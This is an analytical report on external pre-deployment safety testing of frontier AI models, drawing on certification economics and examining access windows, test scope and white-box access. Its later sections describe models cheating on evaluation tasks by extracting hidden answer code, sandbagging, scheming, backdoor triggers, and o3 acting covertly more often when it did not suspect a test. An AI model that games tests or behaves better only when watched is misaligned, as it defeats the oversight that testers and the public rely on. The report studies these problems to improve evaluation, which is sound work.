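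Publication can also encourage repair indirectly, because a developer who expects a finding to become public has more reason to fix the flaw than one who can keep the finding private. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, find that a certifier who improves buyers' information gives the seller a stronger incentive to supply good quality, although quality stays lower than it would be if buyers knew everything.

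### Why a certifier might reveal very little

A certifier without competitors may do best by withholding much of what it learns, even though it sells information. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, models markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. The certifier can discover the quality and chooses what to reveal. In a class of these markets, it does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

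Suppose the products in a market have values spread evenly from $0 to $100. The certifier passes every product that isn't worthless and charges slightly less than $50. If every seller buys a certificate, certified products are worth $50 on average, so buyers pay $50 for them. They suspect that a product without a certificate would have failed, so they offer nothing for it. Every seller is therefore better off paying the fee, even one whose product is worth $95. The certifier collects almost $50 from each seller, and buyers learn almost nothing about what the products are worth.

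A certifier who reported exact quality would earn much less. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) works out this case for evenly spread qualities. Sellers of poor goods no longer pay, because an accurate report wouldn't help them. If testing costs nothing, the most profitable fee on the same $100 scale is $25. Only the better half of the sellers pay it, so the certifier's income averages $12.50 per seller.

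Lizzeri shows that competition between certifiers can instead lead them to reveal everything. In the example, the seller with the $95 product gets the same price as everyone else, so would pay a rival certifier for a more detailed report.

"Tested by" looks a lot like Lizzeri's minimal certificate, but that doesn't confirm his theory. His certifier reveals little because it earns more in fees that way. Most AI testers have no fees to maximise, and they don't bid for customers, so competition between them would not work as it does in the theory. When buyers learn little from AI testing, the causes are more likely to be confidentiality agreements, national security secrecy, or a developer's choice of what to put in its system card.

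Vague certificates are common in other markets. *Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, which give products a pass or a fail, typically keep the exact test results confidential. It also compares the voluntary American label Energy Star, which shows only that a product has met a standard, with the EnergyGuide label, which is required on large appliances in the US and gives their expected energy use and cost.

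### What keeps a certifier honest

In Lizzeri's model, the certifier is vague but doesn't lie. Economists call it capture when a certifier takes a bribe to call a bad product good. Strausz argues that a certifier has a reason to refuse the bribe, because it loses its future business if it is caught lying.

In his theory, a new producer arrives each period with one product. Buyers discover its true quality after using it, and if they catch the certifier in a lie, they never believe it again. With the $100 scale and the $25 fee, a product without a certificate sells for $25, the average value of the goods that sellers don't submit. A false top rating would raise the price to $100, so the producer of a bad product would pay up to $75 for one. The certifier earns an average of $12.50 per period from honest work. The largest bribe is therefore worth six periods of honest income, and the certifier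 will refuse it only if it values future income enough.

Strausz measures this with a discount factor δ, the value today of a dollar that arrives one period later. Let p be the fee and c the cost of a test, both as fractions of the top quality, and let λ be the value to the certifier of each dollar of bribe. One can write his condition for honesty as:

δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − 2p)(p − c) ≥ λ(1 − p)

The left side is the value of future honest work, and the right side is the value of the largest bribe. In the example, with c = 0 and λ = 1, the certifier stays honest if δ is at least 6/7, or about 0.86.

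Under this condition, a certifier may need to charge more than the most profitable fee to stay honest. A higher fee keeps more sellers out of certification, including some with fairly good products, which raises the price of uncertified goods and so reduces what a bad producer gains from a false certificate. Honesty is also easier to sustain when one certifier serves the whole market. If two certifiers split the market in the example equally, each expects half as much future income but can collect the same bribe, so δ has to reach about 0.92. Strausz concludes that price competition tends to leave a single certifier, which is hard to reconcile with Lizzeri's hope that competition brings fuller information.

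Strausz's reasoning depends on buyers finding out the truth. He assumes they always do, and acknowledges that imperfect detection would require a more complicated theory. With AI, the assumption often fails. A flaw that lets someone extract dangerous instructions may never be discovered, or only an attacker may discover it. A tester who missed the flaw through carelessness, or kept quiet about it, might lose nothing.

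A tester who charges nothing has no future fees to lose by taking a bribe, but one who issues no grade has little to offer a briber. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) makes a similar point about Lizzeri's certifier, which producers have no reason to bribe if it reveals nothing.

AI testers depend on future access to models, however, which may weaken their incentive to be honest. Strausz's certifier fears losing buyers if it lies, whereas a tester who needs the next unreleased model has to consider the developer, who can refuse access after an embarrassing report. Strausz allows for such indirect bribes, citing the accounting firm Andersen, which allegedly received lucrative side business in return for approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. These favours are worth less to the certifier than cash, so λ is lower and the temptation is weaker. If each dollar of favours is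 worth only 20 cents to the certifier, the lowest δ that can support honesty falls from about 0.85 to 0.54. Whether access to models tempts testers as side business tempts auditors is an empirical question.

### Sellers who choose which results to show

Buyers can be misled even if every tester is honest, because the seller may choose which results to show them. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, observe that sellers and buyers want certification for fundamentally different reasons, and that sellers use it as a signal. Credit ratings are an example of what can go wrong when the seller arranges the test.

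*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) describes an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. A rating agency sets a fee, gets an imperfect signal of the investment's quality and shows its proposed rating to the issuer, the company selling the investment. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors are sophisticated and understand everyone's incentives, while trusting investors take a published rating at face value and keep their original beliefs if they see none.

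The agency earns nothing from a bad rating, since no issuer will buy one, so it rates everything good when the fee exceeds the expected damage to its reputation. In an invented example, the fee is $1 million and a false rating has a 10% chance of being exposed, which would cost the agency $5 million in future profit. The expected loss is only $500,000, so the agency gives the good rating. Bolton and colleagues expect more inflated ratings in booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail.

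Bolton and colleagues find that one honest rating agency serves the market better than two. With one agency, an issuer that gets a bad rating can only stay silent. If there are two and they disagree, the issuer can publish the good rating and hide the bad one. Trusting investors then overpay, and the benefit of the extra information disappears. Two honest agencies still serve the market better than one that inflates its ratings.

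This differs from Lizzeri's result largely because the certifiers in his theory commit in advance to what they will reveal. Credit rating agencies make no such commitment, and Bolton and colleagues also assume that some buyers are easy to fool.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), as summarised by Bolton and colleagues, also assume truthful agencies and find that noisier information gives issuers more opportunity to shop for a rating. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each agency passes a bad product 20% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. Going to a second agency raises the chance of at least one pass from 20% to 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). If each agency passes a bad product only 5% of the time, the chance rises from 5% to just under 10%. The results of AI evaluations vary with the set-up, so a developer who could collect several opinions and publish one would have a wide range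 of results to choose from.

From what developers and testers have described, AI testing lacks the worst feature of the ratings market, a fee that depends on a good result. A developer that approves what a tester publishes can still choose which results come out. This is harder when the tester is a government institute that can publish on its own, as the British institute did with Astra.

The difference between trusting and sophisticated readers does apply to AI testing, since a trusting reader of Astra's system card might well have read no further than its reassuring summary.

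Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay agencies before the rating, whatever the result, and that agencies publish every rating an issuer has paid for. In their theory, the two rules together produce the best possible outcome. Payment in advance removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings but doesn't stop the issuer from hiding a bad one, so the publication rule is also necessary. AI testing already has something close to the payment rule but mostly lacks compulsory publication.

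Under the proposal, an agency that gets the same fee regardless may do sloppy work, which is why Bolton and colleagues also want somebody to oversee its methods. This weakness applies especially to AI testers, since a tester who charges nothing has no financial reason to work hard either. METR and the government institutes have other reasons, such as scientific reputation and public duty, but a buyer cannot observe how thoroughly they searched.

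Issuers can also obtain a good rating by altering the product until it just qualifies. Bolton and colleagues show that after a bad rating, an issuer will improve the part it sells only as far as the good rating requires. A developer could likewise repair only the behaviour that a test detects. The repair would be real, but it might do little for closely related flaws that nobody tested for.

### When silence is bad news

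A buyer might try to get around selective publication by assuming the worst of any developer who publishes nothing. A well-known argument supports this. Suppose every seller has a test result worth between $0 and $100, which they can publish for free but cannot fake, and buyers know that every seller has one. If silent sellers could get the average price of $50, everyone with a better result would publish. The remaining silent sellers' results would then be worth $25 on average, so everyone above $25 would publish too. This continues until only the worst sellers are silent. Economists call this unravelling, and Asseyer and Weksler's *Certification Design with Common Values* traces it to a group of papers from 1978 to 1981.

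The argument fails if a seller might have no result to publish. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) model this case in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*. At first, the seller knows no more about the quality than the buyers do. She privately chooses a test, which may produce no result. If the result is bad, she can hide it and claim that there was none. Buyers learn which test she took only if she publishes the result.

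On the $100 scale, suppose the test produces an exact result half the time. Buyers have to set one price for all silent sellers, some of whom have nothing to report and some of whom are hiding a bad result. The price settles at about $41, the average value of the silent group. Silence therefore lowers the seller's price, but leaves it far above the bottom of the scale. If the test produces a result 90% of the time, sellers rarely have nothing to report, and the price for silent sellers drops to about $24.

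This gives sellers a reason to choose reliable tests. Suppose buyers expect the seller to use the test that works half the time, and pay $41 if she publishes no result. She could secretly take the more reliable test, publish any result above $41 and hide the rest. She would then get about $57 on average, compared with $50 from the test buyers expect. Buyers anticipate this and pay less when she publishes nothing. DeMarzo and colleagues show that the seller ends up choosing the test that leads to the lowest price when no result is published, which they call the minimum principle.

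However, the seller doesn't need to publish details. The price she gets if she discloses nothing depends only on the results she hides, so she can replace all the good results with a single "pass" and get the same price on average. If a simple pass/fail test is cheaper, or more likely to produce a result, she will choose it. She will also set the pass mark too low. In the example where the test works half the time, a product worth $42 would pass and sell for about $71, the average value of everything that passes. DeMarzo and colleagues argue that a regulator could make prices more accurate by imposing a higher minimum standard.

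Unlike this seller, AI developers usually know a good deal about their product before outsiders test it. In an extension of the theory, sellers with favorable private information choose harder tests to stand out. This gives some support to the idea that a company that offers testers deep access has less to hide. But a harder test helps a seller stand out only if buyers can see how hard it was, and AI developers' contracts with testers are rarely public.

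The worked example shows how quickly innocent reasons for silence weaken it as evidence of a flaw. Suppose the developers of the 1,000 AI models publish every clean result and hide every bad one, and the detection probability is still 0.9. If testers finish testing every model, the only silent developers are the 180 with a bad finding, so silence proves that a flaw exists. Now suppose that half the models have no result because testers had no time for them, and that flawed models were as likely to be skipped as sound ones. These 500 include 100 flawed models, and developers hide another 90 bad findings among the rest. Of the 590 models with no published result, 190 are flawed, or 32%. If testers skip 900 models, the share falls to 21.6%, barely above the buyer's initial estimate of 20%.

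An AI model may have no published test results for many innocent reasons, such as a shortage of testers or the secrecy of classified work. A tester may also have a finding but no right to publish it. The unravelling argument applies only to someone who is free to speak, so the silence of a tester bound by a confidentiality agreement supports no conclusion about the model.

In these theories, sellers who stay silent about quality lose money because buyers pay less for a product that may be bad. But if an AI model helps a stranger break into a hospital's network, the victim is usually not the customer who bought the model. Customers may therefore keep paying full price, and a developer who doesn't disclose such a flaw may lose very little.

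A buyer can still treat a missing report as bad news in some circumstances. The clearest case would be if a developer promised to publish a named tester's report on a particular model and didn't, even though the tester had confirmed that the work was finished and no secrecy rule prevented publication. A buyer might also be suspicious if a developer published such results for three models in a row but not for the fourth, though a change of tester or a new secrecy rule could explain the gap. But if a tester publishes nothing about any model, as the American centre's reported halt to publication might imply, a buyer can't treat a missing report on one model as a warning.

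## How much the access window limits the findings

An outside tester's report may contain little, or be missing, because the tester ran out of time. Testers of recent models have had between three working days and about four weeks before release. More time clearly helps with some tasks, such as designing a new experiment. But some findings are weak because of too few attempts, faulty test tasks or a shortage of staff, and more days with the model would not necessarily fix those problems.

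### The documented windows

Developers and testers often leave out how long a test lasted. METR (2026), for example, reports that it received the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't say how many days the test lasted. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, has the fullest list of known cases. To compile it, miclchen used an AI model to collect quotations from system cards and testers' reports, and spot-checked them, but advises readers to consult the originals. The list includes only models with a disclosed test duration, so it may not be representative. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the same figures in a wider study of what testers receive.

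| Model and release | Tester | Time before release | Version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | METR; miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | Not given | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Earlier checkpoints | OpenAI; miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, starting four weeks before release | First checkpoint on 10 July | miclchen |
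| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AI Security Institute | Under a week; access began 7 days before release | Early snapshot | Charnock and colleagues; miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research | Under a week | Not given | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Early checkpoint, then the final one | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days | Not given | miclchen |
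| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of attacks on the model | Not given | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Not given | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Not given | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Under 12 days | Two checkpoints | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | miclchen |

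Some of these figures are the number of days a tester worked, and others are the number of days between first access and launch. A tester who gets a model a week before launch may have less than a week to test it.

Nearly all of these testers got less time than two published norms call for. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by miclchen, describes at least 20 business days (four weeks) as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, describes the same period as "often necessary" for substantially novel systems. The American executive order of June 2026 instead caps the government's access at 30 days.

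Only METR's work on GPT-5 comes close to the European figure. METR received its first checkpoint exactly four weeks before the release on 7 August 2025, but it had to report earlier for its findings to influence the launch. Lucas Sato of METR mentions an interim report sent to OpenAI on 1 August, which left 17 weekdays for the work behind it.

### Where the days go

METR's dated log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, shows how quickly two weeks of access can run out. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025. The next day it got access to the model's reasoning text and sent OpenAI questions, such as whether training had given the model a reason to hide its abilities. A second checkpoint arrived on 7 November. OpenAI answered the most important questions on the 10th and confirmed on the 11th that the second checkpoint was the final one. On the 12th OpenAI warned that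 a bug might have affected this checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on the 14th.

METR collected all its published results after the warning about the bug, except those labelled as coming from the early checkpoint. It therefore had two days to collect results for the draft, and a week until it published the report on 19 November.

METR could work this fast because it had already prepared most of the test, including 170 software tasks, estimates of how long a skilled person needs for each, and the software around the model, called a scaffold. It spent much of the window running the tasks and checking the results. An AI monitor searched 385 runs for cheating and flagged 27, of which METR's staff confirmed 14 after reading them. Staff examined reasoning text from only 81 transcripts, though METR hopes to cover all its main runs in future.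 They also did not manage to compare METR's scaffold exactly with OpenAI's.

Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build a scaffold suited to the model or repeat tests that failed, so they fall back on public benchmarks and familiar prompting methods, which tend to reveal only the obvious weaknesses. By the British institute's estimates, most of the windows in the table are long enough for its automated question sets and perhaps some manual probing, but too short for its most intensive tests, which take several weeks.

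Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. According to the system card, as miclchen quotes it, Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take "a significant amount of time", and decided not to give any formal assessment "at this stage". This is the clearest documented case of a shortage of time keeping a tester from reaching a conclusion, but it isn't evidence of whether the model was safe. Apollo could presumably have run its existing tests and published the scores, but that would have made the model look more thoroughly tested than it was.

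### Earlier checkpoints and the final model

A developer can lengthen the access window without delaying the launch by giving testers an unfinished version. But Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly during the 20 business days before its release. To give testers four weeks with the final version, a developer would have to stop changing the model and wait to release it.

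How much this matters depends on how far the versions differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 provides some evidence from Anthropic's own tests of several training snapshots. Some did better on chemical, biological and nuclear questions, and others on hacking or working alone. Anthropic used the scores from all the snapshots to assess the model's abilities. An outside tester with only one snapshot can't do that, so a low hacking score might mean only that the snapshot was weak at hacking.

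The total access window can also overstate how long a tester had the most useful version of a model. SecureBio tested GPT-5's ability to help with biological weapons. OpenAI dates the ordinary version SecureBio used to 13 July 2025 and the helpful-only version, which better indicates what a criminal could do, to 26 July. SecureBio could therefore have had the helpful-only version for at most 12 days before the launch.

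OpenAI writes that it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of o3 and o4-mini, but that METR evaluated earlier checkpoints. A tester with access to the final model may therefore not have had time to test it.

Late changes are especially disruptive because they can force testers to start again. METR had to do this because of the bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the British institute had a similar problem with the repaired safeguards of GPT-5.5. A developer could help by reserving a few days for retesting after its last change, even if the access window stayed the same length.

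### Does more effort change the result?

Some behaviour is so rare that testers will see it only if they try many times. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent for its release, the agent failed all 16 attempts at an exercise in gaining higher permissions on a small computer network. A few weeks later, when customers already had the product, OpenAI raised the number of attempts to 30 for the GPT-5 launch, and ChatGPT Agent succeeded once.

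If the true success rate is 1 in 30, the chance of 16 failures in a row is (29/30)^16, or about 58%, so the original test was more likely to miss the ability than to find it. A tester would need 89 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. OpenAI classes the exercise as light, so this miss probably did little harm, but the same arithmetic applies to a dangerous ability. Testers can run many attempts at once, so computing power and the developer's usage limits may matter more than the number of days.

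Letting the model work longer on each attempt seems to have had less effect in METR's tests. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens (word fragments that models read and write) per attempt, its highest budget up to then, but the gains were modest beyond 5 million. METR gave a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models budgets of 2 or 8 million tokens, and expected no substantial benefit from more for all but one of them. These results apply to METR's software tasks and scaffolds, and a better scaffold might make use of a larger budget.

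The choice of scaffold had a much larger effect. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. With METR's usual scaffold, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, METR estimated less than an hour, although the two sets of tasks were not identical. A tester who relied on the developer's scaffold would have badly underestimated the model on these tasks. METR had refined its scaffold before this evaluation, so some elicitation work can be done outside the access window.

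Checking the tasks and runs also changed METR's estimate of the model's time horizon. The estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes when METR excluded seven tasks it had found to be faulty. Counting the 14 cheating runs as failures had lowered it by about an hour. But the main estimate's uncertainty range, 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, was wider than either change, and METR concluded that neither affected its judgement that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5.

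GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same scaffold, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It did not consider any of these estimates robust. Instead, it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. A few more weeks with the model might not have helped much, because METR needed longer tasks that are harder to cheat on, and it can build those without access to an unreleased model.

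Testers are sometimes short of staff time even when no launch is approaching. METR evaluated the DeepSeek and Qwen models after their release and still spent only about one workday on eliciting each model's abilities. Charnock and colleagues assume that staffing stays constant, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. That may be too optimistic for a small organisation with several models to test.

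METR partly blamed limited time for the weakness of its o3 results. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR called the evaluation relatively short, said it had tried only simple scaffolds, and expected more elicitation to produce higher scores. This was an informed prediction, but METR did not report a second, longer test that confirmed it. METR had faced the same problem in September 2024, when it had six days with o1-preview and could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

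Finding flaws after a model's launch does not prove that evaluators had too little time before it. A longer early test might have exposed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, but its team may have needed the released version to find them.

### The dispute over OpenAI's testing time

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). Its sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside (TechBriefly, 2025, *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns*), and the newspaper attributed the change to competition. One person involved with o3 said testing had been more thorough when the technology was "less important" (quoted in Windows Central).

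The complaints concerned which models were tested as well as the number of days allowed for testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says that OpenAI had promised tests for misuse such as building biological weapons, which involve custom data and further training of the model. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had run these tests only on older, less capable models. Outsource Accelerator reports that a former technical employee called it "bad practice" to release a model that differs from the one the company evaluated.

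OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models. It pointed out that no agreed standard required the special training, and said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

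The documents published with o3 a few days later partly support both accounts. METR had 15 days by OpenAI's count and three weeks by its own, so not every outside tester had only a few days. But METR found the time short, and it tested earlier checkpoints. Outsiders cannot easily verify the comparison with GPT-4, which the *Financial Times* said had six months of testing. miclchen notes that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before GPT-4's launch but did not disclose how long they had the model.

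OpenAI's point about automation is reasonable for tests that already exist, since a computer can run them overnight. It is less convincing for the work that testers drop when they are rushed, because people still have to think of new experiments, and METR still needed people to decide which flagged runs were cheating. METR's window was longer for GPT-5 than for o3, and about as short as o3's for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the later record doesn't show a steady decline.

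### When a short window may be enough

Charnock and colleagues note that a longer window requires the developer to provide staff to supervise the testers and risks delaying the launch, which a company with close competitors will take seriously. They also suggest that more limited access could suit a minor update, and deeper access a large jump in ability. AEF-1 similarly applies its 20 days to substantially novel systems.

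METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a short test can build on a longer one. METR had already concluded from its GPT-5 evaluation that modest further progress was unlikely to bring the dangers it studies, such as AI that greatly speeds up AI research. So in November it mainly had to establish whether the new model was a modest step, and two weeks may well have been enough for that. But the conclusion depended on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not independently verify, including that the results fitted the increase in computing power used for training.

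Testing can also continue after launch. OpenAI's outside testers worked on GPT-4o until late June 2024, about six weeks after its release. If a model runs on the company's own servers, late findings can still lead the company to improve its filters or withdraw the model. They are less useful for an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall the copies that people have downloaded.

METR accepts that more time won't remove all the limits of testing before release. After its work on o3, it warned that such testing was "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave the example of a future model that misbehaves less. Training may have made the model safer or taught it to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible to tell which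 from a traditional test before release, because telling the two apart would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

### How to measure the effect of time

The evidence so far on what a longer window adds comes from evaluations that had other purposes. Testers could measure this by recording the day of each serious finding, along with the checkpoint, the number of attempts and the hours of staff work. METR already plots how a model's time horizon changes with the number of tokens it is allowed to use, and could do the same for days of access. The usual windows would look adequate if nearly all serious findings came in the first week of a four-week test, but if many came in the last week, most of the tests in the table probably stopped too soon.

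A developer could run this experiment without delaying a launch. The developer would keep the exact version the testers had, let the same team keep testing it after release for the rest of the 20 business days, and let them publish anything new they found. The team would need to commit to its first conclusions on launch day, so that readers could see which ones the extra time had changed.

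## Who sets the scope, and how deep the access goes

Extra time with a model helps testers only with the questions they are allowed to ask and the parts of the model they can access. These limits depend on which risks the testers look for, which version of the model they get, which safeguards are on, and how much they can see of the model's reasoning, its internal numerical values and the company's records. Developers and testers mostly settle these terms in private contracts, so a buyer who reads that a test found nothing rarely knows which problems the testers were unable to check for.

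### Four choices behind a clean result

Testers usually look for the risks they specialise in, so a developer influences which risks are tested by choosing whom to invite. CAISI concentrates on national security. According to NIST, its agreements with developers also help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", and evaluators from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security. If CAISI finds nothing alarming in a model, a hospital can't infer from this that the model gets drug doses right.

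Testers narrow the question further within their own field. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol focused more on the model's abilities than on its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. METR considers ability the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models. Apollo Research examined the same model for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend, and found no evidence of a "substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the tested baselines". Because this finding is relative to other models, it reassures only readers who already trust those models.

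As long as outside testing remains voluntary, companies keep considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* observes. OpenAI keeps some of this control even in the pilots it announced in November 2026, in which outside evaluators work inside the company. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), Apollo has access only for agreed models, periods and questions, but METR can decide what to probe in one of its two evaluations.

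The developer also chooses which version of the model to hand over. In April 2026, Apollo Research reported on "a representative final checkpoint" of GPT-5.5, which may have differed slightly from the version customers received. A clean result doesn't cover more capable models that the company keeps for its own use, or later changes to the tested model. AISI says that web search, longer inputs and new ways to fine-tune a model may call for another test, and describes testing at intervals throughout a model's life as a more sophisticated approach.

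Testers can ask for a version of the model without safeguards, but the developer decides whether they get one. If testers can't get dangerous help from a model with its safeguards on, the model may still be able to give that help without them. Outside testers of Gemini 1.0 Ultra had this problem because Google DeepMind left on both the safety filters and the safety training, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. OpenAI stresses that tests with lowered safeguards, in turn, measure underlying ability and do not show how its public products ordinarily behave.

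The last choice, how much testers can see, affects how well they can investigate the others. Reading the chain of thought can expose sandbagging, but only if the model's real reasons appear there. Testers may also understand the model fully and still not know how carefully the company monitors it.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels so that developers, testers and regulators can state more exactly what access a tester received. The assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues instead describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

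On the scale, unfinished checkpoints, helpful-only versions and the raw chain of thought count as black-box access, because a tester who has them still only sends and reads text. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning and a limited view of the model's internals. White-box access includes the gradients and all of the activations. Activations are the values a model computes while processing a prompt, and gradients show how small changes inside the model would change its output.

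| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time | Where Charnock and colleagues place it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, chain of thought, and filters that the tester can switch off | System prompt, tools, topics in the training data, the developer's assertions about its own tests, performance of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice, and the minimum under the EU code |
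| 2 | Level 1 plus unfiltered fine-tuning, control over how the model picks words, the probability of each word, and the filters' responses | Level 1 plus a detailed description of internal test methods and more of the product's settings | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| 3 | Level 2 plus all activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, and direct access to the filters | Level 2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and rules for staff access | More than 20 business days | Beyond the state of the art |

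These labels make current practice look better than it is. Level 1 is supposed to be today's best practice, but it includes 20 business days of testing, which hardly any tester with a documented access window received. Level 2 combines kinds of access that outsiders had in separate cases, such as fine-tuning a model in one and seeing word probabilities in another. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had told testers more about its training data than level 1 requires. In January 2026, they wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model, one whose internal values the developer keeps private.

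They concede that they relied on public information, so some private arrangements may go further. They also consider level 2 "clearly within reach" of the leading developers. Outsiders may be starting white-box testing. Goodfire, an organisation that studies how models work internally, is due to use its tools on OpenAI's training runs as part of the November pilots. Infobae reports, however, that Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

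More of one kind of access doesn't necessarily make up for a lack of another. A tester who has the model for only a few days can do little with hundreds of pages of internal reports. Even with the complete training data, a tester who can't look inside the model may fail to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

### What testers can find by looking inside

Casper and colleagues made the first full argument for deeper access in a 2024 paper, to which Apollo Research contributed. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) explains that black-box tests show what a model does, while white-box techniques can also help testers understand why, which justifies more confidence in a claim that the model is safe. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, add that black-box methods have proved unreliable at detecting jailbreaks and backdoors.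 Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs.

Suppose a model has a backdoor that makes it misbehave only if the prompt contains three particular words in the right order, from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion combinations, so a tester who tried a million a day would need more than 300,000 years to try them all. Gradients can make the search far shorter by showing which changes to the prompt bring the model closer to misbehaving, but the search may still fail.

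Grey-box access can save work as well. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box tester needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. A grey-box tester who can see the probability of each word in the answer can multiply these to calculate how likely the answer is. This works only if the model answers without reasoning first and the tester already knows which answer to check.

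Charnock and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Che, Hofstätter and their colleagues as evidence that attacks on a model's internals can uncover dangerous abilities or misaligned behaviour that testers miss when they only send prompts. They also cite work by Taylor and colleagues suggesting that detectors that read a model's activations may help catch sandbagging. But most of the evidence that white-box methods work comes from models whose weights anyone can download. These studies show that examining a model's internals can reveal hidden problems, but not how many problems outside testers have missed in the closed models that most customers use.

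For closed models, the most useful figures concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They come from developers' own tests and from one joint project between a developer and an outside tester.

### Models that recognise a test

*AI Testing Should Account for* (2025) points out that all such testing assumes a model's behaviour during a test is informative about its effects in real use. The assumption fails if the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it. In an early example from Apollo Research, Claude 3.7 correctly noted in its reasoning that it was being tested and decided against misbehaving.

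The more often a model recognises that it is being tested, the less likely testing is to reveal misbehaviour. Let a be the share of runs that the model treats as possible tests, and assume it never misbehaves in them. Let q be the chance that it misbehaves in any other run. A tester who makes n runs sees at least one case of misbehaviour with probability 1 − (1 − q(1 − a))^n.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it never suspects a test, 60 runs give the tester a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. If it suspects a test in 80% of runs, that chance falls to 45%, and the tester needs about 300 runs to get back to 95%. If it suspects a test in every run, more runs won't reveal the misbehaviour, and a longer access window helps only if the tester uses it to build a more realistic test.

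Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning text of OpenAI's o3 and recorded how often the model acted covertly. When they removed passages in which it speculated about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) uses these results to argue that testers need more than standard black-box access, which doesn't let them edit a model's reasoning.

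In the first comparison, the model misbehaved little more than half as often in the unedited test as it did after the edit. Both edits changed the rate in the expected direction, so the suspicion itself probably caused much of the difference. But editing a model's reasoning might disturb it in other ways, and the figures apply only to one model and one set of tests.

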